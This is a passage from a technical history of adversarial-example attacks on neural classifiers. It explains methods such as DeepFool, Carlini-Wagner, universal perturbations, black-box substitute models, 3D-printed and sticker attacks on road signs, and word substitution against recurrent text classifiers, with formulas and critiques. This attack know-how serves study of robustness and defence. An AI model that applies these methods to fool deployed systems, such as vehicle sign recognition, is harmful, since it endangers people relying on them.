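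An attacker cannot choose the class with noise alone. The maxout network classified 45.3% of the noise images that fooled it as 5s and none as 8s, and a CIFAR-10 network often classified such images as frogs. To target a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues drew a noise image and took one gradient step towards that class. On CIFAR-10 this worked 75.3% of the time on average. For aeroplanes, the hardest class, it worked 24.7% of the time, so an attacker would need about four attempts, compared with thousands of generations of evolution. They concluded that the stripes and grids in the evolved images came from the search method and are not necessary to fool a network.

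Evolution does seem unnecessary for small datasets, although they asked for 50% confidence and Nguyen and colleagues had reached 99.99%. They did not try ImageNet, and they expected the single step to do worse with more classes, because a step towards one class may accidentally raise the network's confidence in another. The images that Nguyen and colleagues made for ImageNet by gradient ascent suggest that evolution is unnecessary there too, although that method takes many steps.

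## 2015 to 2018: stronger attacks on image classifiers

By the end of 2014, an attacker who knew a network's weights could either search slowly for a small change to an image or make a larger change in one fast step. Over the next four years, researchers made the search faster and more reliable, learned to attack networks without knowing the weights, and extended the attacks from image files to printed images and solid objects.

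### Changing a few pixels a lot

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack that instead changes as few pixels as possible, each by as much as the image format allows.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" begins with a toy network that had learned the logical AND of its two inputs after rounding. The network's output was 0.11 for the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 for (1, 0.43), although the correct answer is 0 for both because the second input rounds to 0. The output rises steeply in a narrow band and is nearly flat elsewhere, so an attacker who can compute the slope can find the inputs where a small change has a large effect.

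For a full classifier they computed the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output $F_j$ changes as each input $x_i$ changes. The input gradient describes only the loss, whereas the Jacobian has a separate entry for every class. An attacker who wants class $t$ uses it to score each pixel:

$$S(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

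A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the network's output for the target class $t$ or raise its combined output for the other classes. Papernot and colleagues called the map of these scores an adversarial saliency map. The attacker sets the highest-scoring pixel to full brightness, recomputes the map, and repeats until the network classifies the image as $t$ or she reaches her limit on changed pixels.

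Few single pixels pass both tests, so in practice they scored pairs. Suppose one pixel raises the target by 5 but also raises the other classes by 0.1, and another lowers the target by 0.5 but lowers the other classes by 6. Each pixel fails one test on its own, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the other classes by 5.9.

The attack was tested on 30,000 MNIST digits, with each digit aimed at all nine wrong classes. It succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Darkening pixels worked only 64.7% of the time. Digits were hardest to turn into a 1 or a 7.

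Papernot and colleagues also showed people unaltered and altered digits and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more changed. The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study did not test this, since a person can see white specks all over a digit and still read it.

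The method does not scale well to large images. An ImageNet picture for the Inception v3 network has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so comparing every pair of values takes about $2^{36}$ operations at each step.

### Stepping to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted an accurate measure of how close an image lies to a wrong answer. For a linear classifier with two classes and score $f(x) = w^{T}x + b$, where the sign of the score decides the class, exact geometry gives the answer. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle:

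$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

DeepFool applies this formula to a deep network by treating the network as linear around the current image, with the gradient of $f$ in place of $w$. It moves the image to the boundary of this linear approximation, computes the gradient there, and repeats the process until the real network's classification changes. With many classes, it computes the distance to the linearised boundary with each other class and moves towards the nearest. Because these steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, it multiplies the total change by 1.02 to cross it.

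DeepFool needed fewer than three jumps on most images. For GoogLeNet, the L2 length of its average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, since the fast method limits the largest change to any pixel, not the L2 length. But on an MNIST network, a version of DeepFool for the L-infinity norm, which measures that largest change, also made changes less than half as large as the fast method's. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 found changes nearly as small as DeepFool's, but it took over 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network, where DeepFool took 1.1.

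### Why several small steps beat one large step

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show what goes wrong with a single step. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the changes an attacker makes to two pixels, and let the classifier be right as long as this score is positive:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = 1 - x_1 - x_2 + 2x_2^2$$

The unaltered image is at (0, 0), where the score is 1. The gradient is $(-1,\; -1 + 4x_2)$, which is (−1, −1) at the start, so raising either pixel lowers the score. The fast gradient sign method therefore raises both by the full allowance, $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1$, the image moves to (1, 1), where the score is again 1. A shorter step would also fail, because raising both pixels by the same amount $s$ gives a score of $1 - 2s + 2s^2$, which never falls below 0.5.

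Now let her take four steps of 0.25 and recompute the gradient after each.

| Step | Position | Score | Gradient there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.625 | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.375 | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.125 | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 0.25) | −0.125 | not needed |

After the first step, the gradient shows that raising the second pixel further would not help, so the attacker changes only the first pixel in the remaining steps. The classifier is now wrong, and neither pixel has changed by more than 1.

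DeepFool also succeeds here. It jumps first to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.75, 0.25) and finally to (0.875, 0.25), which lies exactly on the boundary. The total change has length 0.910, slightly more than the shortest possible length of 0.902. DeepFool's inventors warned that it does not guarantee the minimum.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, turned the fast method into a repeated one in just this way:

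$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_n + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\big\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of one step. If a pixel moves more than $\epsilon$ from its original value or leaves the valid range, Clip sets it to the nearest allowed value. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" used an $\alpha$ of one brightness level out of 255 and took 20 steps for an $\epsilon$ of 16. The version that starts from a random point near the image is better known as projected gradient descent, and defenders later used it in training.

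"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" added a targeted version of its attack because many mistakes on ImageNet are uninteresting. Several ImageNet classes are breeds of sled dog, for example, and confusing two of them is a minor error. The targeted version aims for the class that the network considers least likely for the original image, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the fast method halved Inception v3's accuracy at the smallest $\epsilon$ tested, 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Raising $\epsilon$ to 32 made little further difference. The toy classifier suggests that a longer step gains little because its direction was right only at the start. The least-likely-class version, by contrast, caused most images to be misclassified even at a small $\epsilon$.

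### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem Szegedy and colleagues had set in 2013, of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class $t$, and rebuilt the search. They wanted an attack strong enough to test a defence called defensive distillation, and it broke that defence. Their version for the L2 norm is:

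$$\text{minimize}_{w}\;\; \left\|x' - x\right\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The change of variable from $x'$ to $w$ keeps every pixel in the valid range. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so $x'$ always lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker can search over $w$ without constraints. If the attacker instead optimized the pixels directly and clipped them inside the objective function, the search could get stuck, because a pixel far outside the valid range has a gradient of zero and gradient descent would not move it back.

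The loss $f$ measures how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score, where $Z$ denotes the network's scores before softmax. When $\kappa$ is 0, the loss reaches zero once the target's score equals that highest score, and the search then only has to shrink the change to the image. A larger $\kappa$ forces the target's score clearly above the others, which makes the example more likely to transfer to another network.

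Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST with random targets. The usual cross-entropy loss always succeeded but needed changes about 25% larger than the margin loss did. Three losses built on softmax probabilities failed on 45% to 56% of the digits. These losses are almost flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the search moves toward the target class without limiting distortion.

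In their formula, $c$ multiplies the loss, not the distortion, so a small $c$ keeps the image close to the original. They searched for the smallest $c$ that gave a successful attack, using 20 rounds of bisection with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each. They also rounded the result to whole brightness levels before checking whether the attack succeeded, which most earlier work had not done.

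"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" used different methods for the L0 and L-infinity norms, since neither gives a gradient search much to follow. To change few pixels, its L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, fixes that pixel at its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. It therefore shrinks the set of pixels that can change, whereas the saliency-map attack starts with none and adds them. To keep the largest change small, the L-infinity attack penalises every change above a ceiling and lowers the ceiling by a tenth each time all the changes fall below it.

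They then ran old and new attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. Each cell gives the average size of the successful changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the success rate.

| Attack | Norm | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 | 48 pixels, 100% | 410 pixels, 100% | 5,200 pixels, 100% |
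| Saliency map | L0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | 0.32, 100% | 0.96, 100% | 2.22, 100% |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91, 100% | untargeted only | untargeted only |
| Carlini and Wagner | L-infinity | 0.004, 100% | 0.006, 100% | 0.01, 100% |
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.004, 100% | 0.064, 2% | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.004, 100% | 0.01, 99% | 0.03, 98% |

The saliency-map attack scores zero because it needed too much computation to run, not because it was tested and failed. In the L-infinity rows, the one-step and iterative methods do equally well when any wrong class will do. With a random target class, the one-step method succeeds 2% of the time and the iterative method 99%.

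The paper states that its attacks were never worse than earlier ones, but on CIFAR-10 with the easiest target class, the iterative method needed an average change of 0.0078 and the new attack needed 0.0092. The large gains were in the L0 and L2 norms. The new attacks were at least ten times slower than the older L2 and L-infinity ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

Papernot and colleagues ran the saliency-map attack on a completely black image and could recognise the digits 0, 2, 3 and 5 in the results, which suggested that the attack found the features of each digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks and could recognise no digits. The digit shapes were evidently not needed to fool the network, and the weaker attack had produced them only because it changed the image more than necessary.

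### One perturbation for most images

All these attacks start afresh with each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation $v$ that changes a network's answer on most photographs:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $k(x)$ is the class the network assigns to image $x$, $\xi$ limits the size of $v$, and $1-\delta$ is the share of images on which $v$ should fool the network. The attacker starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training photographs. If adding the current $v$ to a photograph doesn't change the class the network assigns, she uses DeepFool to compute the smallest addition to $v$ that would. She adds it to $v$, then shrinks $v$ if it exceeds the size limit. She goes through the set repeatedly until $v$ fools the network on a large enough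 share of the photographs.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" (2017) computed each perturbation from 10,000 photographs and limited the change to each pixel to 10 levels out of 255. The perturbations changed six networks' answers on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. These rates include changes to answers that were already wrong. A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, still changed GoogLeNet's answers on more than 30% of new photographs.

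The perturbations also transferred between networks. A perturbation made for any of the six networks changed the answers of the other five between 39% and 74% of the time, and the one made for VGG-19 succeeded more than half the time on each of the other five. This is a stronger result than that of the early transfer experiments on MNIST, because it involves large photographs and perturbations that the attacker had not fitted to those pictures.

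The universal perturbation fooled one of the networks, CaffeNet, on 85% of photographs, while random noise of the same L2 size fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that the decision boundaries around different photographs must therefore run in similar directions. If the directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the network, and such noise is at least ten times larger than the perturbation they found.

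To check, they computed the smallest perturbation for each of many photographs and looked for the directions these had in common. A small number of directions accounted for most of the perturbations. A random combination of the 100 most common directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new photographs. So the shared directions explain part of the effect, but the search still has to find a good combination of them. The result fits the 2014 view that adversarial examples fill broad regions.

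The network assigned most of the fooled images to a few "dominant" classes, although the search was not designed to favor them. The researchers guessed that these classes occupy large parts of the space of images. An attacker may not need photographs. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes a method that searches for the pattern that, as the only input, most strongly activates several of the network's layers.

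### Attacking a model through its answers

In 2005, Lowd and Meek fooled spam filters using only the filters' outputs. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did the same to image classifiers in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They trained a substitute model on the labels the target classifier assigned, then made adversarial images that fooled the substitute and often fooled the target too.

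The attacker first collects a few examples of the kind of input the target accepts, such as ten images of each digit, and picks a plausible design for the substitute. She then does the following:

1. She sends her images to the target and records the labels.
2. She trains the substitute on the labelled images.
3. She makes a new image from each old one by moving it a small distance $\lambda$ in the direction in which the substitute's score for the recorded label changes fastest.
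4. She adds the new images to the set and returns to the first step.

The third step is the important one. In symbols, with $J_F$ for the substitute's Jacobian and $O(x)$ for the target's label, it is

$$S_{\text{new}} = \{x + \lambda\,\text{sign}(J_F(x)[O(x)]) : x \in S\} \cup S$$

Training the substitute on random noise had not worked, probably because noise looks nothing like digits. The new images lie near points where the substitute's label changes, and the target's labels for them show where its own boundary lies. Six rounds increase the set from 100 images to 6,400. The attacker then runs the fast gradient sign method on the trained substitute and sends the resulting images to the target.

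The first target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically for customers. It classified 94.97% of ordinary digits correctly. Starting from 150 digits from the MNIST test set, Papernot and colleagues built a substitute whose adversarial examples fooled the target 84.24% of the time, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3. They built another substitute starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of the test digits correctly, but its adversarial examples still fooled the target 78.72% of the time. A substitute doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its decision boundaries are roughly similar to the target's.

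With 800 queries and a linear substitute, the attack fooled a model hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of digits and one hosted by Google on 88.94%. Reversing the direction of the small moves from time to time and extending only a random selection of images in the later rounds improved the rate against Google. With 2,000 queries, that rate rose to 97.72%.

The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed without knowing the target's design, but none of the targets was a model that a company relied on. The researchers had uploaded the MNIST digits to the commercial services and had the services train the models. Amazon's model was also a linear classifier, the type that had done worst against the fast gradient sign method in 2014, and a change of 0.3 to each pixel is plainly visible on a digit.

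The substitute's design affects the success rate, although the paper concludes that it matters little. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.4, against a local target, the success rate ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs. An exact copy of the target's design did best, and the designs without convolutional layers did badly.

The same method worked on photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, where between 64% and 69% of the adversarial images fooled a locally trained target model. To illustrate the danger, the researchers showed an altered image of a stop sign that the target classified as a yield sign. They made the changes in the image file, though, and an attacker on the street could change only the physical sign.

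### From the file to the object

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still fool a classifier when seen through a camera. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to Inception v3. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive this process. Each row below covers 102 randomly chosen images with an $\epsilon$ of 16.

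| Attack | Correct on adversarial files | Correct on photos of them | Correct on photos of clean prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack, which was nearly perfect on image files, lost most of its effect, while the crude single-step attack lost almost none. Iterative methods such as the least-likely-class attack rely on fine adjustments that printing and photography blur away. Tests with artificial distortions supported this explanation. Changing the brightness and contrast had little effect on the adversarial examples, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of those made by the iterative methods.

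According to the paper, an attacker using the fast method could expect about two thirds of the images to fool the network. The network also misclassified about a fifth of the clean prints, so the attack did not cause all of those errors. The camera also pointed almost straight at the page, whereas a camera in a car or a robot sees objects from many angles.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem of angles by putting them into the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, starts from a range $T$ of things that could happen to an image between the attacker and the classifier, such as rotation, a change of light or camera noise. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ that does well on average over all of them:

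$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\,\big\|\text{LAB}(t(x')) - \text{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class $y_t$. The second penalises visible differences, measured in LAB, a colour encoding in which equal distances look about equally large to people. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so at each step they draw some transformations at random, compute the gradient through each and average the gradients.

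For a solid object, $x'$ is the pattern of colours on its surface, and each transformation renders the object from some viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and light are fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so backpropagation can pass through the rendering as easily as through a network layer. The researchers used 40 pictures per step. They also allowed for colour errors, since their 3D printer did not reproduce colours exactly.

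"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" first tested its attack in simulation, on ten objects with 20 random target classes each. On average, the classifier chose the target class from 83.4% of viewpoints, though the rate was much lower for a minority of objects. The paper then tested a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, using 100 photographs of each.

| Object | Target class | Classified as target | Other wrong class | Correct |
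|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The test covered only two objects, and the attackers knew the network's weights, but it refuted the argument that changes of viewpoint would protect real systems. However, an attack that must work across a wider range of transformations needs a larger perturbation.

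In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a small, conspicuous picture to fool a classifier across many scenes, positions and distortions. When they put a sticker designed to produce the label "toaster" on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with patterned glasses frames, but had fitted them to one wearer's face. Anyone can print a patch and use it in any scene, without knowing anything about the network. Defences against small changes to every pixel may not help, because a patch makes large changes to a few pixels.

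Traffic signs have been the usual example of physical danger since these attacks began. The Robust Physical Perturbations method used black and white stickers to make a classifier assign road signs to a wrong class chosen by the attacker, both in the laboratory and from a moving viewpoint in the field. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) simplified the attack further. It looked for one or two plain black or white stickers that mislead a classifier when placed at the same position on every type of sign, so an attacker could prepare one design for a whole town.

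These results are for models that classify a picture of a sign. A car's vision system first has to detect the sign, then processes many frames of it as the car approaches, and may also have a map that records it. Fooling the classifier is only one part of fooling this system, so success on signs in 2025 does not establish how often a current vehicle would misread one.

### Networks trained to attack

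The optimisation attacks repeat their work for every image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a second network to do the work once. It takes an ordinary image and outputs an adversarial one. With $g_\theta$ for the attacking network and $f$ for the classifier, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \beta\, L_X\big(g_\theta(x_i), x_i\big) + L_Y\big(f(g_\theta(x_i)),\, r(f(x_i), t)\big)$$

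The first term keeps the image close to the original. In the second, $r$ adjusts the classifier's original probabilities so that the target class $t$ ranks first and the other classes keep their order. The attacking network thus learns to change the top class while disturbing the classifier's output as little as possible. Once trained, it generates each new adversarial image in one pass, without computing gradients. The method was tested on MNIST classifiers and on Inception ResNet v2, which was then one of the best ImageNet networks.

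The drawback is that the attacking network learns the weaknesses of the specific classifier it trained against. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the network's images transfer poorly to other classifiers.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced AdvGAN, which is trained like a generative adversarial network. A generator produces a perturbation for each image, and a second network learns to tell the altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that look natural. The attacker needs the classifier's gradients only while training the generator, a setting the paper calls semi-whitebox. An attacker without access to the gradients can train a substitute on the classifier's outputs and use the substitute's gradients instead.

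All of these methods start with a real image and stay close to it. Zhengli Zhao, Dheeru Dua and Sameer Singh dropped that restriction in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used a generative network, which turns a short list of random numbers into a realistic image, and searched over those lists instead of over pixels. They found the list that corresponds to a real image, then tried nearby lists until the classifier's answer changed. The resulting image may differ from the original in many pixels, for example in the slant of a digit, but it looks like something a person might have written.

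In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Yang Song and colleagues created adversarial images from scratch instead of altering existing ones. They used a generative network to produce new images of a chosen class and searched for ones that the classifier put in a different class. A norm can't be used to judge these images because there is no original to compare them with, so the researchers paid people to check whether the images showed the chosen class.

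## 2016: the first word sequences made to fool recurrent networks

Image classifiers and malware detectors take a fixed number of inputs at once, but a recurrent network reads a sequence of any length and updates a running state as it goes. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, April 2016) showed how to fool recurrent networks. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work, and the main experiment used movie reviews in place of intelligence reports.

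Researchers saw two obstacles to fooling recurrent networks. First, the network's state feeds back into itself, creating a loop in the computation to which the chain rule can't be applied directly. The saliency-map attack of 2015 had left this problem open. Second, the network has a finite dictionary, which rules out the tiny changes that work on pixels.

The loop was easier to handle than the finite dictionary, which needed a new idea. Researchers had trained recurrent networks since the late 1980s by unfolding them, and an attacker can compute gradients the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used the fast gradient sign method on a network with recurrent connections, the deep Boltzmann machine, although its inputs were images of fixed size.

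### Unfolding a network over time

Take a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. At step $t$ it combines the new input $x_t$ with its previous state $h_{t-1}$ and produces an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = \tanh(w\,h_{t-1} + w_{in}\,x_t + b_h), \qquad y_t = w_{out}\,h_t + b_y$$

To unfold it, write out one copy of the unit for each step, with the same weights in every copy. If the state starts at zero, the third output is

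$$y_3 = w_{out}\tanh\big(w\tanh(w\tanh(w_{in}x_1 + b_h) + w_{in}x_2 + b_h) + w_{in}x_3 + b_h\big) + b_y$$

The loop has gone, and the chain rule works as it does for an ordinary network with three layers. Let $s_t = 1 - h_t^2$, which is the slope of tanh at step $t$. The Jacobian, with a row for each input and a column for each output, is

$$J = w_{in}\,w_{out}\begin{pmatrix} s_1 & w\,s_1 s_2 & w^2 s_1 s_2 s_3 \\ 0 & s_2 & w\,s_2 s_3 \\ 0 & 0 & s_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

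The zeros are there because no output depends on a later input. Each extra step between an input and an output multiplies the entry by $w$ and by another slope, which is never more than 1. If $w$ is 0.5 and all three slopes are 0.8, the entries in the last column are 0.128, 0.32 and 0.8 times $w_{in}w_{out}$. An attacker who wants to change the third output would get about six times as much effect from a small change to the third input as from the same change to the first.

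The review classifier used a more elaborate unit, long short-term memory (LSTM), which has a memory cell that keeps gradients from fading or exploding during training. Unfolding works the same way for an LSTM, though the formula for each step is longer.

### Choosing a replacement word

The classifier's dictionary held 10,000 common words and one entry for all others, and each embedding had 128 numbers. The LSTM processed the embeddings in order, the next layer averaged the LSTM's outputs over the whole review, and a softmax layer gave probabilities for "positive" and "negative". With only two classes, lowering one probability raises the other, so the attacker needs only one column of the Jacobian. For each word in the review, that column holds 128 numbers, which measure how fast the current class's score changes with each number in the word's embedding.

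The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Record the class $y$ that the network assigns to the review $x$.
2. Make a copy of the review, $x^{*}$.
3. Check whether the network still assigns the copy to class $y$. If it does not, stop and return the copy.
4. Select a word $i$ in the copy.
5. Find the dictionary word whose embedding differs from that of word $i$ in the most helpful signs.
6. Put the new word in place of the old one and return to the third step.

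The fifth step is where the attack deals with the finite dictionary. Written with the norm in its evidently intended place, the rule is

$$z^{*} = \arg\min_{z \in D}\;\big\|\,\text{sgn}(x^{*}_i - z) - \text{sgn}(J_i)\,\big\|$$

Here $D$ is the set of dictionary embeddings and $J_i$ is the part of the Jacobian for word $i$ and class $y$. Where a component of $J_i$ is positive, a larger value in the same component of the word's embedding would strengthen the current class, so the new word should have a smaller value there. The old value minus the new one is then positive, which matches the sign of that component of $J_i$.

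In an invented example, each word's embedding has two numbers. The network classifies a review as negative, the selected word is "dull" with embedding (0.2, 0.5), and the Jacobian for the negative class is (−0.8, 0.3). To lower the negative score, the attacker wants a word with a larger first number and a smaller second one. The last column of the table gives the estimated change in that score, which is the sum of each number's change times its Jacobian entry.

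| Candidate | Embedding | Signs of old minus new | Signs that match | Estimated change in negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (0.1, 0.7) | +, − | 0 | +0.14 |
| quiet | (0.4, 0.6) | −, − | 1 | −0.13 |
| Tuesday | (0.3, 0.4) | −, + | 2 | −0.11 |
| superb | (0.9, 0.1) | −, + | 2 | −0.68 |

The sign rule ranks "superb" and "Tuesday" equally, though one should lower the score six times as much as the other. It also ranks "Tuesday" above "quiet", which should do slightly better. Signs were enough for the fast gradient sign method because the attacker could move every pixel by the same amount. The distances between dictionary words vary, so size matters as well as sign. HotFlip, a method from 2017, ranks replacements by an estimate like the one in the last column.

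With 128 numbers, a perfect match is practically impossible. If each sign had an independent 50% chance of matching, the best of 10,000 words would match about 85 of the 128. Each replacement therefore moves the input only roughly in the direction the attacker wants, and she may need several.

Two surveys of the field classify the method differently. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) groups it with attacks derived from the fast gradient sign method, while *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) groups it with those derived from the saliency-map attack. Both classifications are defensible, since the method takes its use of signs from the fast gradient sign method and its use of the Jacobian from the saliency-map attack.

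### What happened to the reviews

Papernot and colleagues trained the classifier on a little over 2,000 reviews and tested it on 500. It classified every training review correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews. They then attacked 2,000 training reviews, which averaged 71.06 words, and made the classifier misclassify all of them by changing an average of 9.18 words, or about 13%.

The 100% figure means only that every search ended, because the algorithm has no limit on the number of changes and stops only when the network gives the wrong answer. The figure of 9.18 words is more informative, but the paper does not compare it with replacing words at random, which would have shown how much the Jacobian contributed. Szegedy and colleagues had made a similar comparison with noise in 2013, and their result depended on it.

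The attacked reviews also came from the training set. The gap between 100% accuracy on training reviews and 78.21% on test reviews suggests that the network had largely memorised the training reviews, and its classifications of memorised reviews may be easier or harder to change than those of new ones. Papernot and colleagues did not report an attack on the 500 test reviews.

They also didn't specify how to select the word in the fourth step. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* treats the choice as random and attributes grammatical errors to it, but the original description has only "Select a word". The choice affects the result, because an attacker who starts with the words that have the largest gradients should need fewer changes. As printed, the algorithm also uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout, even after it has replaced several words. Someone repeating the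 experiment would have to guess at these details and might not reproduce the figure of 9.18.

The one altered review in the paper originally read "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The algorithm replaced the first word, giving "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and the network classified it as positive. A person would still read this as a complaint, so the new classification is an error, but anyone can see that something is wrong with the sentence. Spammers used a similar trick when they padded their messages with innocent words, and Papernot and colleagues observed that the algorithm inserted words with strongly positive connotations. The classifier averaged over the whole review, which may have made it more vulnerable to a single such word.

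They did not ask people to read any of the altered reviews. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives another example, from its own version of the attack. Three replacements moved the classifier from 100% negative to 97% positive on a review of a bar: "used" became "traditions", "to" became "gs" and "not" became "quibble". The first two make nonsense of the opening sentence. The third removes a negation, so it damages the meaning as well as the grammar. This is not quite a fair test of the 2016 method, because the later version tried every dictionary word to find the one that most lowered the correct class's score, and its purpose was to make a rival method look better. Still, nothing in the 2016 algorithm would have prevented these replacements, because it uses only the signs of embeddings and has no rule about grammar or meaning.

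Papernot and colleagues called the work an initial effort and acknowledged most of these gaps. They wanted future work to improve the grammar and meaning of the sequences and make them indistinguishable to people. They also called for tests on other recurrent networks, datasets and types of data, and for a version of the attack that did not need the network's weights. Their own black-box attack on image classifiers used a substitute model, but they expected adapting it to recurrent networks to take more research.

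### When the output is also a sequence

Some recurrent networks return a whole sequence, such as a series of forecasts, and "the wrong class" has no meaning for them. Papernot and colleagues therefore restated the attacker's problem. She picks an output sequence $y^{*}$ and looks for the smallest change $z$ that brings the network's output within a distance $\Delta$ of it:

$$\min_{z}\;\|z\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|f(x+z) - y^{*}\| < \Delta$$

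The size of $z$ could be the number of steps she changes. To change output step $j$ without changing the others, she looks for inputs whose Jacobian entries are large in column $j$ and small in the other columns.

Their rule for which way to move each input is to multiply the sign of the Jacobian entry by the sign of the desired output. Read literally, this rule can move the output the wrong way. If the output is 0.9 and the attacker wants 0.5, the desired value is positive, so the rule pushes the output further up. The attacker needs the sign of the desired output minus the current one.

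To test the method, the researchers generated 100 pairs of random sequences, each ten steps long, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. They altered the numbers so that each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier, then trained a small network to predict the outputs. In the example they printed, the attack targeted one number in output step 5 and one in output step 8. It made large changes to only two input numbers, one in step 4, one step before the first target, and one in step 6, two steps before the second. The Jacobian therefore seems to have captured the dependence they had built in.

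That example is the only evidence. Papernot and colleagues gave no success rate or average error, leaving those measurements to future work for lack of space. The inputs were ordinary numbers that the attacker could change freely, so the experiment tested unfolding but not the search for legal words.

### Changing embeddings without changing words

A month later, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the dictionary problem by never returning to words. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long list $s$ and perturbed the list directly:

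$$r_{adv} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s)$$

This moves the embeddings a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that most quickly lowers the probability of the correct class $y$. They recomputed the perturbation at every training step and trained the network to classify the perturbed text correctly too. Training could have made the embeddings so large that the perturbation became negligible, so they rescaled every embedding to a standard mean and variance.

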